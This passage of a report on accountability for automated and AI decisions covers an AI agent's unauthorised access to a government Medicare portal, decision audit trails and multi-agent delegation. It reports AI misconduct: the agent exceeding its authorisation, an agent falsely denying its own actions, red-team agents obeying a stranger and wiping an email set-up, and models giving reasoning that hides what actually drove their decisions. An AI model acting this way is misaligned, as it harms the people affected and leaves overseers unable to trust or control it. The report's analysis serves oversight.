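But the extra month did not produce an accurate account. OpenAI's email said that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Meanwhile, the agency was running a portal, unaware of a weakness in it that OpenAI knew about. Kwon now thinks it is better to tell people early, even with partial information, and this case supports that view.

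OpenAI also had a much better channel than a public inbox. The Guardian reported that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, in which case the news had also failed to reach the top of OpenAI.

OpenAI evidently had a rule for deciding when to notify. It told another Australian agency, the Institute of Health and Welfare, about related activity only on 24 September, and explained that this activity fell below its disclosure thresholds. It has not said what those thresholds are, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was bad or staff were slow to apply it to the Medicare portal.

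### Nine days inside the government

The email described a "security vulnerability", so the cybersecurity team checked whether it was real, began to fix it and told its technology executives. That response was sensible but incomplete. OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had done something unauthorised to a government system, which matters to people outside cybersecurity. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the email, but the agency first contacted the company for details 12 days later.

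The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the government's inquiry into its own response. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also faults the government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

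An escalation rule based on severity would have had the same problem. The breach did little damage, so a junior analyst could reasonably have left it in the queue. It needed to be escalated because of who had done it and because it had not happened in Australia before.

### Who answered for the breach

Kwon appeared before parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon conceded that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". Altman did not attend, which Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, treats as a way of limiting publicity. The committee could still question OpenAI and pass judgement on it.

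Consequences are harder to find. OpenAI apologised, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it said it would "take accountability" partly by helping Australia work out how companies and governments should handle such incidents. That help may well be useful, but a measure the company chose for itself is not a consequence in Bovens's sense. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. When a reporter asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

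The government has focused mostly on preventing future incidents. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies that do not report incidents quickly. It is also considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. These measures might make other companies more careful, but they do not hold anyone accountable for what happened in June.

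The review was less independent than the Royal Commission. PM&C carried it out with several other agencies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Services Australia, whose staff took a day and a half to open the email, therefore helped judge how well the government had handled it. That does not make the review's fairly critical findings wrong, but nobody outside the government could press for more.

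### Missing and untransmitted knowledge

An overseer may fail to act because nobody has the necessary information, or because somebody has it but it never reaches a person who can use it. Investigators need to distinguish these cases because the remedies differ.

| | Robodebt | Medicare portal breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped it | Ministers and the heads of the two departments | OpenAI, by restricting or watching the agent; Services Australia, by securing the portal |
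| What nobody involved knew | What each person had earned in each fortnight | That the breach had happened, until August |
| What some people knew | That averaging was probably unlawful, from 2014 | That the breach had happened, from August |
| Where that knowledge stopped | Between the minister's briefing and Cabinet; later, with senior officials and in an unfinished legal draft | With OpenAI's security team, then with the agency's technical staff |
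| What people had written down | Legal advice, briefings, complaints and tribunal rulings | Records of the agent's runs, unexamined for weeks |
| Who answered | Ministers and officials to a Royal Commission, from 2022; some officials to disciplinary and anti-corruption bodies | OpenAI's chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, within four months |

In Robodebt, the problem was overwhelmingly that people did not pass on what they knew. The department did lack fortnightly earnings data, but only because it chose to stop asking employers for it. The breach began as a case of missing knowledge, but in August it became a failure to pass knowledge on.

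Robodebt also shows something the distinction leaves out, which is that knowledge can reach people with authority, or those very near them, and make no difference. Taylor's complaint reached the head of the department's office, the briefing reached Morrison, and the deputy secretary already knew. People with power had a reason not to act, because the promised savings depended on averaging, so it would be wrong to call this poor communication.

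### What better records would have supplied

The department could have noted in each Robodebt file that the fortnightly earnings were an estimate nobody had confirmed with an employer or a payslip. Recipients would have known what to dispute, and a manager could have counted how many debts rested only on such estimates. A running list of tribunal rulings, with the reason for each, would have shown that the department kept losing on the same point of law. A change history for the Cabinet proposal could have recorded who removed the reference to new legislation, and on what advice. Everyone involved would then have found it much harder to say later that they had assumed somebody else had settled the matter.

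At OpenAI, a more detailed log of the agent's actions would have added little, because the existing records were good enough to reveal the breach once people looked. It would be more useful to know which staff members decided, on or after 12 August, not to notify Australia yet, what they knew, and whether they asked anyone senior. Nothing published so far answers these questions. An independent investigator could also use the agent's own logs to establish what it took and whether it touched any credentials.

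### What a duty to escalate would have changed

A duty to tell one's superior would probably not have stopped Robodebt, since several people did that or were themselves the superior. A duty to refer legal doubts outside the department might have, if it kept officials from leaving the question open. For example, officials who received advice that a program was unlawful could have been required to refer it to the Solicitor-General within 30 days, and the program could have been barred from beginning or continuing without a written reply. The 2014 advice would then have required an answer before the first automated debt, and the 2018 draft would have required one about a year earlier than it actually came. A similar rule could have required the department either to appeal against a tribunal ruling like Carney's or to apply it to everyone in the same position.

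If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within three days of documenting the Medicare breach, the agency could have had the email by 15 August, 26 days sooner. The government is considering a deadline of this kind. If the agency's staff had been required to pass on any report of an AI system acting without authorisation on the day they read it, the Prime Minister's office would have known on 11 September instead of 19 September. Together the two rules would have removed roughly 34 of the 92 days. They would not have shortened the first 54 days, when nobody had noticed the breach.

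## What a decision audit trail has to record

A decision audit trail is kept so that an outsider can judge a decision, and this purpose affects what goes into it and who can change it. Neither Robodebt's officials nor OpenAI had kept their records for that purpose.

### Logs, trails, explanations and audits

Software writes a system log as it runs, listing requests, errors and response times, and engineers use it to find faults. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that such tools assume a single organisation writes the log, reads it and can edit it. That is fine for fixing bugs, but not for a dispute in which the organisation has a reason to alter the log.

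*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to decisions by the people in charge, such as approving a model or waiving a control. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was answering that day, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. Much of this information is probably scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads. An audit trail puts it in one sequence with shared identifiers, so nobody has to rebuild the sequence from memory.

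An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. The reviewer, the supplier or the model can give one, at the time or years later, and it may be wrong. In an audit, somebody compares the trail, the explanations and the system's behaviour with a standard and reaches a finding. An organisation can keep an excellent trail that nobody audits. A trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, so even a good auditor still has to work that out.

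### Replaying a decision and judging it

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), independent researcher Oleg Solozobov develops a theory of decision audit trails for fraud detection and similar systems. The paper separates compliance evidence, which shows that people followed a process, from governance evidence, which lets others reconstruct the process and judge whether it was adequate for the risks.

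The lender could produce compliance evidence for refusing the electrician a loan with one line, "Human review completed, 10.26." That line is true, but it doesn't show that the reviewer had about six minutes, could not grant a loan and knew nothing about the training data. Governance evidence also has to date from the time of the decision, because a manager who writes down the reasons a year later already knows the outcome.

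Solozobov also distinguishes having enough data to replay a decision from having enough to evaluate it. If the lender has kept the application and the model, it can rerun the model and get 612 again. This shows that the software worked as configured and that nobody altered the score. To evaluate the refusal, someone has to ask whether the right data were available, whether the model was suitable for a self-employed applicant and whether the case met the conditions for an override. These questions can't be settled by a replay, just as rerunning Robodebt's averaging would have reproduced the wrong debts without showing that they were wrong.

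### Six groups of fields

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) turns the theory into a template for records that software can check for completeness. Each record covers one decision and has six groups of fields. The table fills them in for the electrician's refusal, with invented times and version numbers.

| Group | What it holds | Entry for the refusal |
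|---|---|---|
| Context | What set off the decision, each input with its source and version, and the settings in force | Loan application; two years of accounts; that morning's credit file; settings of 2 November |
| Logic | The rules and model versions, the score, how they combined, and the output | Supplier's model 3.2 gives 612; threshold rule, version 7, refuses below 620; output: refuse |
| Boundary | Other systems that fed or will use the decision, and what each side promised | Score comes from the supplier under a contract with an accuracy target; training data withheld; result goes to the review queue |
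| Quality indicators | Confidence, gaps in the data, known problems, level of risk | All inputs present; known problems: supplier has declared none; 8 points below the threshold; high risk |
| Human override | Whether anyone changed the output, who, with what authority, and why | No override |
| Time data | When it happened, its number in the sequence, the hashes that protect it, how long to keep it | 3 November, 10.02; record 20,418; hashes of this record and the previous one; full detail |

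The boundary group is unusual because Solozobov, after comparing more than 25 existing formats, found no other source that treats the links between systems as a separate requirement. This group matters to the electrician because the supplier is outside the lender's layers of oversight. If the supplier turns out to have known that its data held few self-employed borrowers, the entry "supplier has declared none" is evidence against it. Without that entry, the supplier could say that somebody had mentioned the problem on the phone.

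Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier could protect its trade secrets by publishing a signed summary with a pointer to its own log, while keeping the underlying data private. The summary could give the share of self-employed borrowers in the training data in one line.

Only ten of the template's fields are always compulsory. They cover the template's version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether an override occurred, the time, the sequence number, the hashes and the level of detail. A minimal record of the refusal would therefore show little more than that a mixture of model and rules refused an application at 10.02 and nobody overrode it. That record would be valid, but the lender could not use it to answer the electrician. Solozobov intends minimal records for routine decisions made at high speed, and recommends the full version for high-stakes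 ones.

### The reviewer and the threshold

Anyone who overrides the system must record an identifier, a role and a reason, but when a reviewer leaves its output unchanged, the entry can be just "no override", with no mention of the reviewer. The hiring teams in which only people who disagreed with the AI had to explain themselves had the same problem.

The template can fix this if the lender logs the reviewer's confirmation as a separate human decision linked to the refusal, because the identifier and reason then become compulsory. The record also needs to include what the reviewer saw of the case. Bindschaedler and colleagues' template, which is for AI agents, records the prompt shown to the approver as well as the approver's identity. They also recommend a digital signature that ties the approver to the particular action, which makes it harder to add an approval afterwards in somebody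 else's name.

The threshold is harder to account for, because the record identifies version 7 of the rule but the template has no field for who set the threshold at 620 or why. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, discuss a similar cut-off, above or below which software flags a chatbot's answer as unsupported. Setting it means trading false alarms against missed errors, so they call the choice an accountability decision and want its justification recorded. The lender's threshold trades wrongly refused applicants against unpaid loans. Ojewale and colleagues would log its approval as a separate event, with an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions.

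The refusal therefore needs two linked records.

| | Reviewer's confirmation | Approval of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Reviewer 17, whose name the lender keeps separately | Risk committee, with the member who proposed the change and each member's vote |
| Decision | Let the refusal stand | Raise the threshold from 600 to 620 (version 7 of the rule) |
| What they saw | The application, the score, the threshold and the stated reason, "irregular income"; copy of the screen attached | Monthly totals of refusals and defaults; no breakdown by occupation |
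| What they could do | Confirm or object, but not grant a loan | Keep or move the threshold, or suspend the model |
| Reason given | "Income varies a lot, agree with score" | To reduce losses |
| When | Opened 10.20, confirmed 10.26 | 14 April |

The trail includes the votes because "approved by the committee" would hide who was responsible, which is the problem of many hands. With all three records, a regulator could see within minutes that the electrician would have passed under version 6, that the committee never looked at who would fail under version 7, and that the reviewer had no way of knowing about the training data or the committee's papers. The records would not show that the electrician would have repaid. If evidence of that arrives later, the lender should add it as a new linked record and leave the original unchanged.

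### Where a model meets a rule

In a system like the lender's, evidence is easily lost between the model's score and the rule that acts on it. In Solozobov's example, a fraud system sends a transaction for review if its score reaches a threshold of 0.75. A transaction scores 0.72, passes without review and later proves fraudulent.

Data scientists usually own the model in such a system, while a business or compliance team owns the rule. The two teams may keep their logs in different formats and delete them after different periods. If only the rule's log survives and it says "no review required", nobody can tell whether the model scored the transaction at 0.72 and nearly caught it, or at 0.02 and missed it completely. If only the model's log survives, nobody can tell which threshold applied that day, or whether anyone had asked if 0.75 was right for this type of transaction. Each team can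 truthfully say that its own part worked. To find the fault, an investigator needs the score, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the rules that the software evaluated, all attached to the same transaction.

Solozobov grades designs by how many of the six groups they can fill without extra equipment. Systems that use only rules fill five, systems that combine a model with rules fill three, and a model with a human reviewer fills one. He is judging typical designs and has not measured any real systems. His grades still suggest that an explicit threshold makes a decision easier to examine, provided somebody keeps the records on both sides of the join.

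A complete record can still be wrong, because it contains the data the system received, which may not be the data it should have received. A transaction that should score 0.85 might score 0.62 because a table of recent activity had not refreshed. Replaying its record would reproduce the same score, and the record would look like that of a harmless transaction. There would be no case file either, because the score was too low for a review. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of inputs against their sources, however detailed the record is. A lender's records have a similar gap, because the lender never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

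### A model's stated reasons

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but several studies show why it is risky for an organisation to file that text as the explanation for a decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on decisions about job candidates, loans and university applicants. The researchers created pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, counted how often the decision changed, and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited the attribute. In a test with 2,500 synthetic loan applications, one sentence about religious affiliation made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, the model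 treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Two other models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and their reasoning mostly didn't mention the tone.

These are small effects in models from 2025. An AI system wrote the paired applications and may sometimes have changed more than the attribute under test. But a lender that read only the stated reasons would have found nothing to investigate.

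*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models given a planted hint usually chose the hinted answer and constructed a justification for it, but almost never mentioned that the hint had influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary prompts too, and concludes that stated reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. Auditors can sensibly follow the same rule, treating an obvious error or a forbidden criterion in the reasoning as a warning but giving little weight to reasoning that looks clean.

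The same caution applies to what an AI agent reports about its own actions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done, so the record must not depend on the agent's account. Separate software should record what the agent asked to do and what actually ran. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this but leave out the model's reasoning. They argue that the reasoning varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it. I would still keep any stated reason that a reviewer read before deciding. "Irregular income" belongs in the electrician's file as something the reviewer saw, even if something else turns out to have lowered the score.

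A better way to find out what lowered it is to change the input and see whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method because the true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two quantities "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict the results of such experiments.

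The lender could rescore the electrician's application with the same total income spread evenly over the year. If the score rises above 620, uneven income made the difference. But the lender can do this only if it has kept the application and the exact version of the model that scored it.

### How chained records expose a change

A trail is worth little if the lender can quietly edit it. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

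*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)*

Here *eᵢ* is the content of record *i*, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous record's hash, ‖ means joining the two together, and *H* is the hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

In a simplified example, we compute each hash by tripling the previous one, adding the applicant's score, and keeping only the last two digits. The starting value is 0, and the electrician's refusal is the second of three decisions.

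| Refusal | Score | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598 | 3 × 0 + 598 = 598 | 98 |
| 2 (electrician) | 612 | 3 × 98 + 612 = 906 | 06 |
| 3 | 574 | 3 × 6 + 574 = 592 | 92 |

Suppose that somebody at the lender changes 612 to 592, so that the electrician appears to have failed under the old threshold as well.

1. An auditor recalculates the second hash, gets 3 × 98 + 592 = 886, and keeps 86. The stored hash is 06, so something has changed.
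2. The culprit replaces 06 with 86. The third hash should now be 3 × 86 + 574 = 832, which gives 32. The stored hash is 92, so the mismatch has moved to the third record.
3. The culprit replaces 92 with 32. The whole chain is consistent again.

A mismatch shows the auditor roughly where to look, but not who changed the record. The auditor needs a backup to restore the original score. The toy hash is also easy to defeat, since a score of 512 would have produced 06 as well. Real systems commonly use SHA-256, for which finding a second input with the same hash is infeasible in practice.

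### Rewritten chains and missing records

The last step of the toy example works with real hashes too. A computer can recalculate a million of them quickly, so anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point. For this reason, *Traceable World State* (2026), a paper on robot systems, describes its log as "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof". Detecting a complete rewrite requires something outside the culprit's control, such as a digital signature, a timestamp from another organisation or a copy of an earlier hash. If the lender had sent the number 92 to its auditor that evening, the mismatch with the new number, 32, would have exposed the change.

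The auditor should also receive the number of records. If someone deletes the third refusal, the remaining chain ends correctly at 06. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for biosecurity screening, notes that without the count, such a chain looks the same as one that was always shorter.

*QCIVET* (2026) also recommends other outside anchors, such as public logs, timestamp authorities and blockchains, to guard against a consistent rewrite of every record. Bindschaedler and colleagues put hashes on a public blockchain for about $2.30 per 100,000 events, but they think this is justified only when the parties have not agreed on a neutral keeper beforehand. For internal audits, they think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. A lender and its regulator can agree on a keeper, so a daily message with a hash and a count would probably be enough for them. None of these measures ensures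 that the entries are true, because someone who controls the computer can record a false score from the start, and the chain will preserve it.

A chain also doesn't reveal an event that never entered it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes an agent that gets permission to refund $450 and issues the refund. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The remaining chain still verifies, and nothing in it shows that a record is missing.

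Shaw tested a system that decides whether agents may use their tools. The system saves each decision before announcing it, and does not answer if it cannot save. Across 70 runs, Shaw crashed, froze, disconnected or otherwise disrupted parts of the system while it handled 155,946 requests. A separate program kept its own list of the answers it received, and none were missing from the system's chain of saved records. In five comparison runs, Shaw let the database confirm each record before it was safely stored. Crashes then lost seven decisions that the program had already received, yet every chain still passed verification.

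The separate list is the part worth copying, because the lender could compare its refusal records with the refusal letters it has posted, and any letter without a record would reveal a gap in the records. A record without a letter needs care too. In Shaw's tests, the system recorded 287 decisions that never reached the program and 4,548 that arrived too late, so a recorded permission did not prove that anything had happened afterwards.

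Refusing to act without a record suits a lender, because a loan application can usually wait an hour. A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain may prefer to continue and note that the record is missing. Shaw's system allows either, but its default is to continue, so an organisation that wants the stricter rule has to switch it on.

### Real and ceremonial review

The electrician's file shows that the reviewer opened it at 10.20 and confirmed the refusal at 10.26, but not whether the reviewer read the accounts in those six minutes. Solozobov accepts that his records cannot distinguish a substantive review from a ceremonial one.

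Review times can help identify rubber-stamping. A confirmation after two seconds is hard to defend, though a long interval doesn't prove careful review. The template records only how long overrides take, so the lender has to add times for confirmations, because that is where rubber-stamping occurs. Written reasons also help, at least until reviewers learn which phrases the software accepts. If 400 confirmations contain the same sentence, someone is probably pasting it.

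Solozobov concedes that filling in his template's fields can become a formality, like any other paperwork, and that compliance alone is not enough. To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, someone has to test them as well as read what they wrote.

### Cost, privacy and self-protection

For most decisions about people, a full record needs little storage. Solozobov estimates that each one takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, so a lender that refuses 1,000 people a week would fill about a gigabyte a year at most. Full records are harder to keep for very fast systems, and he considers them infeasible above roughly 100,000 decisions a second. Saving records safely also takes time. In Shaw's system, which ran on a laptop, it took about 45 per cent of the server's time for each decision when traffic was light. A single customer could still typically get 58 decisions a second without long delays, far more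 than the lender would need. Reading records takes more resources than keeping them, as OpenAI found when it went back through its agents' old runs.

Privacy is a harder problem because the electrician's file contains accounts and a credit history, which a trail could keep long after the lender had any other use for them. Solozobov recommends storing personal data as hashes by default. An auditor could then confirm that a particular application was the one the model scored. But if the lender had deleted the original application, nobody could read it or rescore it with the income spread evenly, so the hash would protect the electrician's privacy but make the complaint harder to investigate.

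Encryption is a better choice where someone may need to evaluate the decision. The lender stores the application so that nobody can read it without a key, and destroys the key when it no longer needs the data and no law requires keeping them. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each record its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can open only those three. The protection is weaker against a court, which could demand the master key for a whole batch.

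Reviewers have privacy interests too. A trail that times every confirmation could easily be used to make them work faster, leaving even less than six minutes for each file. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers, and they want access to the logs to be limited and auditable.

People who know that an investigator may read their words will also write to protect themselves. A reviewer may add "considered in full" to every file, and a manager may phone instead of emailing, or leave unwelcome legal advice in draft, as Robodebt's officials did. The people who design the trail are also tempted to protect themselves. If managers have it record every click by the reviewers but not the committee's discussions, they will create a moral crumple zone, in which reviewers take the blame because only their actions are on record.

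No design can fully prevent this, and Ojewale and colleagues leave the question of whether having a trail changes how people behave to future experiments. Automatic capture should still help with the facts. Few committees would volunteer that they raised a threshold without looking at whom it would affect, but if the software attaches the committee's papers to the approval, the omission is on record without anyone having to report it.

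## Accountability when AI agents delegate to other agents

A record of a single decision is not useful when the decisions are spread across several AI agents. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, can split a task and delegate the parts to other agents. Those agents may belong to other companies and may delegate parts of their own work. This creates a delegation chain, and the person who set the task may not know which companies worked on it.

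### A refusal produced by four firms

In a new version of the lender's case, an orchestrating agent replaces the scoring model. It plans the work on each application, gives parts of it to other firms' agents, combines the results and recommends approving or refusing the loan. For the electrician, it requests a credit check from a credit agency's agent. It also sends 24 scanned pages of accounts, one per month, to a document-reading firm's agent. That agent passes the scans to an extraction firm's agent, which turns them into tables.

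Winter was the electrician's busiest season, but the extraction agent cannot read the pages for last December, January and February, so it returns only 21 tables. The document agent treats the missing months as months without income and writes that the business earned nothing last winter. The orchestrating agent recommends refusal, and the reviewer, who sees the summary but not the accounts, confirms it.

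| Firm | What its agent did | What its log shows | What the firm did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Assigned the work, combined the results, recommended refusal | The summary, the credit report, the recommendation | That three months were missing, or that the extraction firm was involved |
| Document firm | Summarised the accounts | 24 scans sent on, 21 tables received, one summary | What the electrician earned last winter |
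| Extraction firm | Turned the scans into tables | 24 scans received, 21 tables returned, three reading errors | That the tables would help to decide a loan |
| Credit agency | Checked the credit history | No missed payments | Anything about the accounts |

This kind of mistake is common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that leave out important information and others that guess at what is missing instead of asking. It cites a study in which miscoordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems. The main remedy it recommends is to replace free text with a fixed form. If the summary had included a "months covered" field, the lender would have seen 21 instead of the 24 it expected.

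### Three breaks in the record

Solozobov argues that chains like this break the assumptions behind his template for decision records in three places.

The decision is spread across agents. The document agent's guess led to the refusal, but nobody at the document firm decided to refuse a loan, and a record of only the orchestrating agent's final step would omit the guess. Solozobov therefore treats the decision as a graph, with a node for each agent's contribution and an arrow for each handover, and wants a record at every node.

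The evidence is split between firms, each of which keeps its own logs in its own format, with no shared identifier linking them to the electrician's application. One agent's instructions to another may exist only in text that the software discards when the task ends. The remaining records usually show what an agent did, but not what it was authorized to do. For example, the extraction firm's log cannot show whether its agent was supposed to return partial results or stop.

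Responsibility is ambiguous because the orchestrating agent is nominally in charge but cannot see how the other agents work, while the document agent controls the summary but has little information about the loan. The agents belong to different firms, so no common manager has to answer for both, as one would inside a single company.

Solozobov gives multi-agent systems his lowest grade because they can fill none of the template's six groups of fields without extra equipment. He proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits on its authority, what it delegated and what it returned, with identifiers linking each record to the one above. He expects this to fill four of the groups in part, but not the other two, which include the one for the model's logic. The scheme also needs every firm to cooperate, and a lender cannot force a commercial supplier to reveal how its agent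 reached a result.

He also proposes that tracing responsibility with such records gets harder as chains grow longer and branch more, and that tracing it without them is impossible for a chain of any size. No one has tested either claim yet. The second looks too strong, because the extraction firm's ordinary log, which shows 24 scans in and 21 tables out, would be enough to find the fault here if a court or a contract could make the firm produce it. But the lender doesn't know the extraction firm exists, so it can't ask for the log.

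### Approval from the wrong person

Agents in a chain also have to establish whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher, Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, had no authority over Ash but asked it to keep secret a made-up password she had emailed to it. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash wiped the email set-up on its own machine, lost access to its mail and reported that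 the secret was gone. Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and had to reinstall the software.

Ash asked for confirmation before doing something destructive, but it asked Natalie, who had no right to give it. A log entry reading "account reset, confirmed twice" would look like careful oversight unless it also recorded whose account it was and what authority Natalie had over it.

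Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with Natalie, Chris, the developers of the agent framework, the company that trained the model or the agent itself, and they leave the question open. No forum can call the agent to account, but Natalie could be made to answer for approving the reset of an account she knew was not hers, and Chris for running an agent that would take such an order from anyone who wrote to it. The framework's developers have a better defence than the list implies because, according to the paper, the research team chose to give the agent unrestricted control of the machine. The model's developer could reasonably be asked to explain why the model complied under pressure from a stranger.

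Chris was also the main victim, which makes the case unusually simple. If the mailbox had belonged to the lender and held loan applications, the applicants could have demanded an explanation from the lender, and it would not have been enough for the lender to blame Natalie.

The paper also shows how easily an account of an incident can become inaccurate. Its discussion of responsibility describes the owner as losing their "entire mail server", but according to its detailed report, the mailbox remained intact. Anyone who assigned blame from the discussion alone would overestimate the damage.

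Improper instructions can also pass from one agent to another. In another case, an outsider persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could edit, and the agent shared the link with a second agent unprompted. The experiment was designed to find failures, so it cannot show how common they are. The agents also refused some requests, such as forging the sender of an email and altering stored messages.

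### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that when AI agents are autonomous enough, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. The elected-dictatorship theorem concerned who could have prevented an outcome, while this one concerns how to share responsibility for it among people and AI agents. It requires any division to satisfy four axioms:

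- **Attributability:** a party can have a share only if its actions affected the chance of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** a party's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome, given what it knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share is large enough to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1, so no responsibility is left over.

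The theorem applies only if people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. If the orchestrating agent sends recommendations to the reviewer and gets nothing back, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agents are. Suppose instead that the lender lets the orchestrating agent adapt to the reviewer's behaviour during the day. If the reviewer rarely opens long summaries, the orchestrating agent requests shorter ones from the document agent, and these affect the reviewer's next decisions. The reviewer and the two agents then form a loop.

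In the theorem, an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* measures how often the agent takes actions that its human supervisor would have been unlikely to choose. *Epistemic autonomy* is the proportion of the information in the agent's beliefs that its supervisor does not share. Λ is the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop.

Suppose the orchestrating agent scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the document agent scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so Λ is 0.72. The argument then runs as follows:

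1. Some outcomes depend only on what the members of the loop do, so only these three can have a share of responsibility for them.
2. Each member has to predict what autonomous agents will do, so none can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. No share can be larger than that.
3. The three shares therefore total at most 3 × 0.28 = 0.84.
4. They have to total 1, so 0.16 of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

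In general, responsibility is left over whenever Λ exceeds 1 − 1/|Cₘᵢₙ|, where |Cₘᵢₙ| is the number of members in the smallest loop that includes both people and AI agents. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If the lender restricted the document agent until its executive autonomy fell to 0.75, Λ would be 0.60, and the three members could take up to 1.20 between them, more than enough. This proof does not use non-vacuity.

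These are extreme levels of autonomy. A loop of three passes the threshold only if each AI agent in it takes actions its supervisor would have been unlikely to choose, and does so more than two-thirds of the time. Most lenders would switch off such an agent. Even in the paper's invented examples, a hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, and the trading system crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga increase its agents' autonomy.

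### Foresight and rare accidents

The foreseeability axiom can conflict with completeness even when no AI is involved. Suppose that two clerks and a reviewer process applications on paper, and one time in a thousand a missing page causes a wrong refusal. If none of them could have given this accident a probability above 0.1 per cent, their shares can total at most 0.3 per cent, but completeness requires 100 per cent. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1, which excludes accidents like this one.

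The limit on foresight also fails for common outcomes. If the lender refuses 90 per cent of self-employed applicants, the reviewer can predict a refusal with 90 per cent confidence without knowing how the agents work. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes a term for how often an outcome occurs overall, but the final limit of 1 − Λ omits it, so the exact threshold is unreliable. The more general idea that foresight is limited is still plausible, because people and agents who keep adapting to each other may each foresee little of what they will produce together.

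Tibebu and Shemtaga base the axiom partly on the idea in tort law that liability should scale with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability is about what caused a harm that has already happened, so it doesn't follow that someone's share should be tiny because the harm was unlikely beforehand.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their model on 3,000 computer-generated groups, each with five people and five AI agents, random levels of autonomy and random connections. Every group above the threshold had responsibility left over, and no group below it did. This result was guaranteed, because the amount left over comes from the formula 1 − |Cₘᵢₙ|(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is above the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that these tests check only the model's internal consistency. The researchers have not yet measured autonomy in a working system.

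In a further test with mostly high levels of autonomy, 6.9 to 27.2 per cent of groups had no acceptable division, depending on how large a share had to be to matter. These percentages reflect how the researchers generated the groups, so they are not an estimate of how many real systems have the problem.

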